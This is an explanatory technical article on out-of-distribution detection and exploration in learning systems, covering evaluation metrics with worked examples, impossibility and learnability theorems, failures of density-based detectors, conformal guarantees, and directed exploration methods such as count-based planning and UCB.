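# Whether learning systems can detect unfamiliar inputs and direct their exploration toward them

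## What unfamiliar inputs and exploration mean for a learning system

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. To build one that can tell a stop sign from a billboard, designers collect examples of both and adjust the program until its answers fit. The examples are always a limited sample, and sooner or later the program meets something outside it. Researchers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection try to make the program recognise such inputs. Researchers on exploration study how programs that choose their own actions can seek out data they lack. Statisticians have studied unusual data points for decades, but OOD detection is a young field. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017.

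### An airplane among cats and dogs

Suppose engineers train a neural network to classify photographs as cats or dogs. For each photograph, the network computes a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise the picture. From the features it computes one number per class, and a function called softmax turns the two numbers into probabilities that add up to one. If someone then gives the network a photograph of an airplane, it still has to divide the probability between "cat" and "dog". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to show how the output can mislead. If the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, the network may put it in one of the two classes with high confidence, although it looks like neither. This can happen because training gave the network no reason to learn what distinguishes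 cats and dogs from everything else.

The training photographs came from particular cameras, websites and animals. The training distribution is an idealised description of that source, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of picture and label. An in-distribution input is a fresh draw from the same source, and an OOD input is a draw from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of how different the other source must be, even in earlier theoretical papers, and proposed a strict one. A second source counts as OOD if, for every δ below one and every ε above zero, some region of inputs and labels holds more than a fraction δ of the second source's probability and less than a fraction ε of the training source's. This means that nearly everything from the second source falls where the training source produces nothing. Airplane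 photographs meet this definition when the training collection contains only cats and dogs, but a new batch of cat photographs with a few more Siamese does not, even though its distribution has changed.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, don't set a fixed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because knowing it in advance would require a perfect detector. Instead, they state what they count as out-of-distribution (OOD) for each dataset. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise describes a continuum of interpretations. A detection result therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs the researchers counted as unfamiliar.

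The airplane is a case of semantic shift because it belongs to a class the system never trained on, so no available answer is correct. A cartoon of a cat is a case of covariate shift because it looks unlike the photographs, but its correct label is one the system was trained on. If x is the input and y is the label, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). Semantic shift adds values of y that the training data lacked, and it normally changes p(x) too, since new classes also look different.

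Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. Zhang and colleagues argue that it shouldn't reject a blurry picture of a dog, because people would still call it a dog and the classifier might have labelled it correctly. Yang and colleagues report that most of the field concentrates on semantic shift for the same reason, but they allow exceptions, such as a medical imaging model, which should perhaps refuse any input that departs from its training conditions. Anthony and colleagues take this stricter view and count ink marks on photographs of skin lesions as OOD, because the marks make the diagnosis worse. The two shifts also interact. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that when familiar and unfamiliar objects in a stream of images undergo the same change of weather or lighting, detectors built on knowledge of the training distribution drop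 to about the level of guessing.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, as a fox resembles a dog. Far-OOD inputs, such as a page of printed text, plainly do not. Benchmark builders draw this line in different ways. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a suite of standard tests, near-OOD datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also differ obviously in style. Its successor, by Zhang and colleagues, still groups datasets by content for small image collections. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, it groups them by how difficult they are for existing detectors. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how the groups were defined. Resemblance is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. Anthony and colleagues found that detectors on a skin-lesion classifier typically caught red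 ink, which resembles the lesions, more easily than black ink, which does not.

Anomaly detection is an older field that looks for inputs that differ greatly from the rest, whatever their source. If hairless cats are rare among the training photographs, an anomaly detector may well flag one, even though it came from the training source and the distribution hasn't shifted. Li and colleagues use this difference to separate anomaly detection from OOD detection. Yang and colleagues add the practical difference that an anomaly detector treats all normal data as one group, whereas an OOD detector works alongside a classifier that must still tell cats from dogs. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also set apart misclassification detection, which concerns familiar inputs that the system gets wrong, such as an ordinary dog classified as a cat.

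### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

Most detectors compute a novelty score for each input and flag the input if the score is at least a threshold λ. The score is meant to be higher the less familiar the input is, and can be as simple as one minus the highest class probability. Many papers score familiarity instead and flag low scores, which is equivalent.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier comes with such a detector, and the engineers test it on ten pictures. The scores below are invented.

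| Picture | Source | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | familiar | 0.05 |
| Cat on a chair | familiar | 0.10 |
| Dog in a car | familiar | 0.20 |
| Airplane | unfamiliar | 0.25 |
| Cat in a box | familiar | 0.30 |
| Fox | unfamiliar | 0.40 |
| Rabbit | unfamiliar | 0.50 |
| Dog half hidden by a sofa | familiar | 0.60 |
| Truck | unfamiliar | 0.70 |
| Page of text | unfamiliar | 0.90 |

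AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. Five unfamiliar and five familiar pictures make 25 pairs. The airplane outscores three of the familiar pictures, the fox and the rabbit each outscore four, and the truck and the page of text each outscore all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

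FPR95 uses a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts as familiar at that threshold, so lower is better. With only five familiar pictures, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must lie just above 0.60. The detector then also accepts the airplane, the fox and the rabbit, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 0.6.

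A single unusual picture can change FPR95 much more than AUROC, because FPR95 depends heavily on the strangest of the familiar inputs. If the half-hidden dog had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, AUROC would have risen from 0.84 to 0.92, while FPR95 would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, because only the airplane would still get past the threshold.

Published FPR95 figures are also hard to compare because papers define the measure differently. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use the definition above, and so does *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat the unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. To catch all five unfamiliar pictures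 in the table, the threshold must drop to 0.25. The detector then also flags the cat in the box and the half-hidden dog, which gives 2/5, or 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the same ten scores under the definition above. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC avoids this problem, because swapping the positive class and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order.

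Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain why accuracy is an inadequate measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. When unfamiliar inputs are this rare, most of a good detector's alarms can be false. If ten of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the detector will raise about 50 false alarms among the other 990. Even if it catches all ten unfamiliar inputs, roughly five alarms in six are false. AUROC and FPR95 don't show this because they don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

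### Uncertainty that data can reduce

The half-hidden dog and the airplane are difficult for different reasons. The dog comes from the training source, but the picture shows so little of it that careful people might disagree about the animal, and more labelled photographs would not settle the matter. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the data itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having seen enough, and more data would reduce it.

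A coin toss involves two kinds of uncertainty, one about the coin's chance p of landing heads and one about the result of the next toss. An estimate of p from n tosses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a fair coin is 0.25 after four tosses and 0.005 after ten thousand. By then almost no uncertainty about p remains, but the next toss is still as unpredictable as the first.

A classifier's output probabilities do not separate doubt about which known label fits from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Li and colleagues object that many detectors treat the first as if it were the second. Such a detector flags familiar but ambiguous pictures and misses unfamiliar ones that the classifier labels with confidence. In an early study, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability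 of 91%. Although that probability was misleading as a measure of confidence, ranking inputs by it still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher values.

### Systems that choose what they observe

The cat-and-dog classifier takes whatever pictures people give it. An agent is a system that acts in an environment, observes the result and acts again, so its own behaviour determines which data it gets. One example is a wheeled robot that has to find a charging station in an office building. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, which doors are open and how much charge remains. The robot usually observes only part of the state. An action is a move it can make, such as turning left or driving forward. Its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and learning means changing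 that rule. An episode is one run from start to finish, which might end when the robot reaches the station or its battery dies.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents in this way, changes the policy to collect more reward. Task reward is a number tied to the job, perhaps 1 for reaching the station and 0 for everything else. This gives no guidance to a robot that has never found the station, because every route it has tried has earned 0. Designers may therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for example whenever it enters a room for the first time. The total reward at each step is then often r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic, where the designer picks the weight β. An intrinsic reward of this kind is a novelty score used to direct the agent toward similar inputs, rather than to reject the input as a detector would.

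The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty matters in practice when the robot earns intrinsic reward for prediction error, the gap between what it expected to observe and what it observed. A new corridor produces a large reward at first and less as the robot learns its layout. A screen of random static keeps producing reward indefinitely, even though the robot learns nothing from it.

### Four steps from noticing to learning

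To direct its own study toward the unfamiliar, a system has to do four things.

1. Notice that an input is unfamiliar. The airplane in the table defeats the detector here, since at 0.25 it passes under any threshold that accepts all the familiar pictures.
2. Judge whether the input is worth studying. Random static may get a very high novelty score and still have nothing to teach.
3. Act to get more data about it. An agent can drive closer or try something. In active learning, the system chooses which unlabelled examples people are to label. An ordinary classifier can do neither.
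4. Learn from that data. A classifier with two possible answers cannot store what it finds out about airplanes until someone gives it a third, and a system whose parameters stay fixed after training cannot store it in them at all.

A system can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the ones before or after it. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving system that should raise an alarm and hand over to the driver when it detects a scene unlike any in its training. Its designers wanted it only to notice such scenes. A robot that drives about at random will enter new rooms and may learn their layout without detecting that they are new, so good exploration is weak evidence of good detection. Some research programmes combine several of the steps. Yang and colleagues describe novelty detection, in which researchers look for new classes and value them as material for later learning, and open-world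 recognition, which aims at a machine that detects new images, labels them as new classes and keeps learning. Even open-world recognition, as they describe it, does not include deciding whether a new thing is worth the effort.

There are four kinds of evidence on these steps. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but real systems may not meet them. A controlled experiment can isolate a cause. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the objects in their test photographs and left the rest of each picture unchanged, so they could attribute a change in detection to colour, for the models and images they used. Tests of language models show how a model responds to chosen questions or tasks, but outsiders seldom know its training data well enough to be sure what is unfamiliar to it. For a similar reason, Anthony and colleagues excluded large pretrained models, whose training data probably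 included the test images. Observation of systems in use covers the inputs people actually send. It can establish that a failure happens but seldom gives a reliable rate, because nobody has labelled the inputs that went unnoticed.

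## What has been proved about detecting unfamiliar inputs

The designers of a detector have samples of familiar data but seldom know what unfamiliar data it will receive. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, work out the consequences by treating detection as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that an input x comes from the familiar distribution P. The alternative is that x comes from some other, unspecified distribution Q. The detector must judge each input separately, using that input's score.

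### Every fixed score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed score, there is some distribution Q, different from the distribution P of familiar inputs, whose inputs the detector flags exactly as often as familiar ones. Its AUROC against Q is therefore 0.5, no better than guessing. This holds even if the designers know P perfectly, so more training data would not help.

For example, suppose the familiar data are rolls of a fair die, and the score is the probability of each roll under a fair die. Every roll scores 1/6. Rolls of a loaded die that always lands on six also score 1/6, so the score cannot distinguish the two dice. Twenty sixes in a row would suggest that the die is loaded, but the detector has to classify each roll on its own.

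Zhang and colleagues show the same thing with continuous data. They take P to be a two-dimensional bell curve whose density depends only on the distance from its centre, then move every sample onto a diagonal line without changing that distance. The plotted samples look very different from the original cloud, but their densities under P have the same distribution as before.

The proof generalises this trick. A score reduces an input with many dimensions to one number, and Q can have probability distributed differently among inputs with the same score without changing how often each score occurs. The result therefore requires that different inputs share scores, a condition that *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states explicitly in its restatement. A score that reduces thousands of pixel values to one number will normally meet this condition.

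The Q in the theorem depends on the score, so a Q that defeats one score may not defeat another. A score that measures distance from the diagonal, for example, would easily detect the rearranged samples, but it would miss samples from some other Q. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only when researchers have stated which unfamiliar distributions they want to detect.

### Why low density is not the same as being unfamiliar

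A natural choice of score is the density p(x) of the familiar distribution, with low values flagged as unfamiliar. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar and these inputs have density q(x), then

P(unfamiliar | x) = α q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p(x) shows that x affects the answer only through the ratio q(x)/p(x). An input can be rare among familiar data and still be almost certainly familiar, if it is much rarer still among unfamiliar data.

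If familiar data come from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data come from N(2,1), the familiar density is 0.054 at both −2 and 2, so a density score gives both points the same score. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If both sources are equally common, a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar.

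To find the AUROC of the density score, let X be a familiar draw and Y an independent unfamiliar one. The density falls with distance from 0, so the score ranks a pair correctly when |Y| > |X|. This is the same as Y² − X² > 0, or (Y − X)(Y + X) > 0. Both Y − X and Y + X are normal with mean 2 and variance 2. Their covariance is Var(Y) − Var(X) = 0, so they are independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.9214, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). The product is positive when both have the same sign, so

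AUROC = 0.9214² + 0.0786² ≈ 0.855.

Suppose a deliberately wrong model, N(−10,1), replaces the true density. Practically all the data lie to the right of −10, where this model's density falls, so the novelty score rises with x. The score orders a pair correctly when Y > X, which has probability Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921. No detector can do better on this task, because the true ratio e^(2x − 2) also rises with x and so gives the same ranking. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, ranking by this ratio catches the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs at every false-alarm rate.

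The wrong model has the higher AUROC only because its error happens to be in the right direction. If the unfamiliar data came from N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the true density would still give 0.855. If half the unfamiliar data lay on each side, the wrong model would give 0.5 and the true density would still give 0.855. No score can beat the density in that case, because q(x)/p(x) then rises with distance from 0 in both directions. Density is therefore a sensible choice when nobody knows which side the unfamiliar data lie on, although it isn't the best score when they all lie on one side.

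Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with images. They treated the output of Glow, an image model, as the familiar data, so they knew the true density exactly. They then partly trained a second model on 40,000 of Glow's pictures and used photographs of celebrities as the unfamiliar data. Detection using the true density reached an AUROC of 0.96, while detection using the second model's density reached 0.98. The second model gave both kinds of picture densities lower than the true ones, but the drop was larger for the celebrity photographs.

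Another defect of density is that it depends on how the data is encoded. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the formula for a change of coordinates. If an invertible function f maps x to f(x), the new density is p(x) divided by |f′(x)|, the factor by which f stretches the space around x (in several dimensions, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant). Stretching a region therefore lowers its density, and squeezing it raises the density. Re-encoding images reversibly loses no information, but it can completely change their ranking by density. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, whether an input counts as anomalous shouldn't depend on the encoding, and density scores fail this requirement.

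In the one-dimensional example, replacing x by Φ(x) spreads the familiar data evenly between 0 and 1. The familiar density is then 1 everywhere, so every input gets the same density score. The ratio of q and p doesn't change, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. A detector that ranks inputs by this ratio has the same AUROC, 0.921, in any coordinates, but building one requires knowing q.

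A region of high density can also contain very little probability. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent draws from N(0,1), the density would be highest where all of them are zero, but almost every image would lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from that point, because the volume near it is so small. A density score would therefore rank an all-zero image as the most familiar image possible, even though such an image would almost never occur.

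### When image models gave foreign pictures higher likelihoods

These problems became prominent after a surprising experimental result. A deep generative model is a neural network trained to produce new data like its training data, and some kinds also compute a density or probability for any input, usually called its likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such models could give higher likelihoods to pictures from a different dataset than to pictures like those in training. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, and models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues point out that for these pairs of datasets, flagging low-likelihood inputs as unfamiliar is worse than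 guessing.

Nalisnick and colleagues then proposed a test based on typicality in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average, and in high dimensions it holds nearly all the probability. For a single image, the test measures how far its log-likelihood is from the training average in either direction, so it can flag images of house numbers whose likelihood is too high. It worked in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues built a different test, also based on the mismatch between typical and high-density regions.

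Zhang and colleagues doubt that typicality explains the failure. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. The sequence of 100 heads isn't typical, although it is 3²⁵, or roughly 850 billion, times as probable as any given sequence with exactly 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence would make a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, so small size and high probability are no reason to prefer the typical set.

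They blame errors in the models instead. They argue that a house number would never appear among genuine CIFAR-10 pictures, however many one drew, so its true probability there is zero and the model is wrong. Such an error can ruin detection while barely changing the usual measures of a good generator. Suppose a million familiar pictures are equally probable, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar picture then has probability 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 of each familiar one. Yet the average log-probability of familiar pictures falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, and 99% of what the model generates is still correct.

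This seems to contradict Le Lan and Dinh, who hold that even a perfect density model can fail, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density of familiar data is positive everywhere, so a change of coordinates can reverse the density ranking of any two inputs. Zhang and colleagues assume that this density is exactly zero for the unfamiliar pictures in question, and no change of coordinates can raise zero above a positive number. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

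Other researchers tried to repair the models or the scores. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko and colleagues found that normalizing flows, which compute likelihoods through a chain of invertible steps, learned correlations between neighbouring pixels that were not specific to the training pictures. They also found that changing the architecture could push the flows toward the content of the images. Several groups divided the likelihood by that of a second model, trained on distorted inputs or on general images, as a stand-in for the unknown q. This method works only as well as the second model matches the unfamiliar data. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods trained on distorted inputs failed on certain datasets. More recently, Li and colleagues examined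 diffusion models as well as flows and concluded that generative approaches still have fundamental limitations.

### When a detector can be learned

Since no method can handle every Q, theorists have asked which restrictions make the problem solvable. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied this question using the standard theory of machine learning, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results to AUROC.

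In this setting, an algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, then picks a classifier h from a set H that the designers fixed beforehand, such as all the classifiers a given network can represent. The classifier gives each input either a known label or the label "unfamiliar". Its risk is its average loss, (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h), where R_in and R_out are the losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, which the algorithm isn't given. Detection is learnable over a family of pairs (P, Q) of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if one algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk available in H as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. Detection can therefore be learnable even if every classifier in H performs poorly.

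Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires, for every α and every pair,

min[(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h),

where each minimum (strictly, an infimum) is over H. A single classifier must be nearly the best on familiar data and nearly the best on unfamiliar data at the same time. The two normal distributions violate this. Accepting everything gives R_in = 0 and flagging everything gives R_out = 0, so the right side is 0. With α = 1/2, however, the best rule flags everything above 1 and gets 16% of each kind wrong, so the left side is 0.16. The best cut-off also moves with α. It is 1 when half the inputs are unfamiliar and about 3.3 when one in a hundred is, and familiar samples contain no information about that share.

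Detection therefore isn't learnable over the family of all pairs unless every classifier in H separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs in the same way. A detector for the two normal distributions can still reach an AUROC of 0.921, but without knowing α it isn't guaranteed to find the best trade-off.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable even over the family of all pairs in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, if three conditions hold. Each input must be flagged by at least one classifier in H, there must be no limit on how many inputs a classifier in H can accept, and H must have a finite VC dimension, which is enough for learning in ordinary classification. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can split in every possible way.

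*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result by dropping the restrictions on H. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, so an algorithm that accepts inputs it hasn't seen may accept unfamiliar ones, while an algorithm that flags them may reject most new familiar data. No algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) on all non-overlapping pairs, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. This bound is a quarter when half the inputs are unfamiliar. The proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice for learnability whenever H contains a perfect classifier, using a counterexample with a VC dimension of 1.

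The positive results need further assumptions. For fully connected networks and several common scores, Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough network makes detection learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7400 possible images even at 32 by 32 pixels. With one familiar class, H must also contain nearly every way of dividing the possible inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, so the result is little help in practice.

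A more useful condition is that the familiar and unfamiliar data together cover the input space fairly evenly. A region with no familiar samples must then belong to the unfamiliar data. Detection is then learnable if the hypothesis class H has limited complexity and contains a perfect classifier.

Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker kind of learning, in which the number of examples needed can depend on the distribution and no single limit holds for all distributions. Their results for non-overlapping data follow.

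| Further assumption | Learnable with no common limit on sample size | Learnable with a common limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how sharply the familiar or the unfamiliar density can change | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
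| The familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and its distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

For the second row, the detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because no unfamiliar input is that close to an example, and it flags fewer familiar inputs as the examples accumulate. In the convex case, the detector can accept everything inside the smallest convex shape around the examples. This fails if nearly all the familiar data lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because a polygon with its corners on the circle misses almost all of the edge.

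### A guarantee on false alarms but not on misses

One guarantee needs no assumption about Q. The designers set aside n familiar examples that played no part in building the score, and compute the score of each. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives the standard formula for a conformal p-value, which for a novelty score becomes

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

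The detector compares the new input's score with the scores of n set-aside familiar examples, and p is the fraction of these n + 1 scores that are at least as high as the new one. It flags the input if p is at most some threshold, such as 0.05. If the new input is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 set-aside examples, p is at most 0.05 only when the new score is among the top five of 100, so the detector flags a familiar input at most 5% of the time. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally probable, so it no longer applies if, for example, a new camera changes how familiar pictures look.

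The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. A random number would flag 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of unfamiliar ones. In the one-dimensional example, with a large set-aside sample and a 5% limit, the true density catches about 52% of draws from N(2,1), and the wrong model centred at −10 catches about 64%. For draws from N(−2,1), the true density still catches 52%, but the wrong model catches about 0.01%. The false-alarm rate is 5% in all four cases, so a user could not spot the misses from the p-values. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also rules out a general bound on misses. For every score that meets its condition, there is some distribution Q of unfamiliar inputs for which a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 95% of draws.

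The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of set-aside examples, and an unlucky set can produce more false alarms. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) developed p-values that remain valid for the particular set the designers have, and a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds at every threshold at once. They also proved that ordinary conformal p-values allow control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This control is useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare, because most alarms can then be false even at a 5% false-alarm rate. But a detector can meet a limit on the false discovery rate by raising very few alarms, so the limit doesn't protect against misses either.

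### Whether natural data are easier than the worst case

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice, despite the impossibility theorems, because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the worst case lacks. This is reasonable, since no ordinary source of images produces every density exactly as often as it occurs in the training data. Real images also fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. This matters for the method that accepts inputs near training examples, because the number of examples needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with its dimension.

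But structure can also hurt detection. The image models did worse than guessing on house numbers, which were ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that smooth pictures such as these occupy a much smaller volume than textured ones, so a model would easily overestimate how likely they are. If so, a regularity of natural images caused the failure.

The helpful properties are also hard to verify. The second row of the table requires designers to know the width of the gap, which they can't determine from familiar samples alone. The gap may not exist in raw pixels, though Garov and Chaudhuri note that it can appear in the features of a suitably trained network. But Li and colleagues found that the features most useful for detecting one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of others.

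The case for natural structure is therefore stronger for far-OOD inputs, where a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible, than for near-OOD ones. Fang and colleagues warn that the distributions may overlap in some near-OOD tasks, a situation their impossibility theorems cover, and they call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri's result for densities that change gradually covers some near-OOD cases, but it also assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

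## What has been proved about exploring the unknown

An agent's actions determine which data it gets, so theorists have asked how much experience it needs before it acts nearly as well as possible in an environment it initially knew nothing about. They have almost exact answers for small environments.

### Why random exploration fails

Suppose the wheeled robot has to reach its charging station through a row of ten rooms. Each room has two doors. One leads to the next room (or, from the tenth room, to the station), and the other leads back to the first room. The correct door is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The robot earns a reward of 1 at the station and 0 everywhere else.

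A robot that picks doors at random must choose correctly ten times in a row, which happens in 1 of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. Each added room doubles that number, so with thirty rooms the chance is about one in a billion. Because every failed attempt earns 0, an agent without directed exploration keeps acting at random until it first reaches the end, as *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) points out for a similar chain.

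Many agents usually take the action that currently looks best and occasionally take a random one, which is called dithering. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) shows that the losses from dithering can grow exponentially with the length of a chain of states. Dithering can also do worse than always acting randomly. In the experiments of *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a purely random agent solved a chain of length 11 within 5,000 episodes, while an ε-greedy agent, which acts randomly with a fixed probability ε, solved chains only up to length 8 because it tried random actions less often.

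### An agent that counts

Now suppose the robot can recognise each room, and records how often it has used each door and where the door led. If a room has an untried door, the robot takes it. Otherwise it takes the door that leads on. The robot tries left doors first, and the correct doors in the first four rooms are right, left, left and right.

| Attempt | Doors taken, starting in room 1 | Wrong door discovered |
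|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left door of room 1 |
| 2 | right, left, left, left | left door of room 4 |
| 3 | right, right | right door of room 2 |
| 4 | right, left, right | right door of room 3 |

On the fifth attempt, the robot walks through the first three rooms by doors it knows, tries the right door of room 4 and enters room 5. Every failed attempt ends at a wrong door that the robot had never tried before. There are ten such doors, so it reaches the station by the eleventh attempt. A failure in room i takes i moves, so the robot needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 moves for the failures and ten for the success. A robot that chooses doors at random needs 2,046 moves on average.

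Counting alone would not achieve this, because a robot that always took the less-used door of its current room would use both doors of every room equally often. Of its first 1,024 attempts, 512 would reach room 2, 256 room 3, and one the station, which is no better than chance. The successful robot also plans, walking through familiar rooms to reach unfamiliar doors. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this deep exploration. In the paper's example, a chain of N states, dithering and short-sighted methods need on the order of 2^N episodes, while deep exploration needs on the order of N.

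### Optimism under uncertainty

In this chain, the agent learns where a door leads by trying it once. If a door sometimes sticks or rewards vary by chance, the agent needs to try repeatedly and have a rule for when to stop. The most common principle is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if each option were as good as the data still allow.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the idea with a gambler who faces several slot machines. The average of N noisy payouts has a typical error proportional to 1/√N. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm therefore plays the machine with the highest value of

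average payout + c/√N.

Suppose c = 1, machine A has paid an average of 0.6 over 100 plays, and machine B has paid an average of 0.5 over four. A scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the gambler plays B. If B's average stays at 0.5, its score falls to 0.7 by the 25th play, and the gambler returns to A. Chen and colleagues analyse a version in which c is √(2 log(T²/δ)), where T is the total number of plays and δ is a small probability of error. This makes the bonus large enough that a machine's score rarely falls below its true average payout.

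In an environment with several states, the agent also has to value actions that merely lead toward uncertain places. UCB-VI, an algorithm that Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, does this by working backward from the last step of an episode. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it computes

Q(s, a) = min{ r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + b(s, a), H }.

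Q(s, a) is an optimistic estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. P̂ is the agent's estimate, based on its counts, of the probability of moving to each next state s′. V(s′) is the highest Q value in s′ at the next step, and b(s, a) is a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. H is the number of steps in an episode, which is also the largest possible total reward if the reward per step is at most 1. An untried door in room 7 therefore raises the value of the door that leads to room 7, and so on back to room 1. The robot that only compared counts within a room did not do this calculation.

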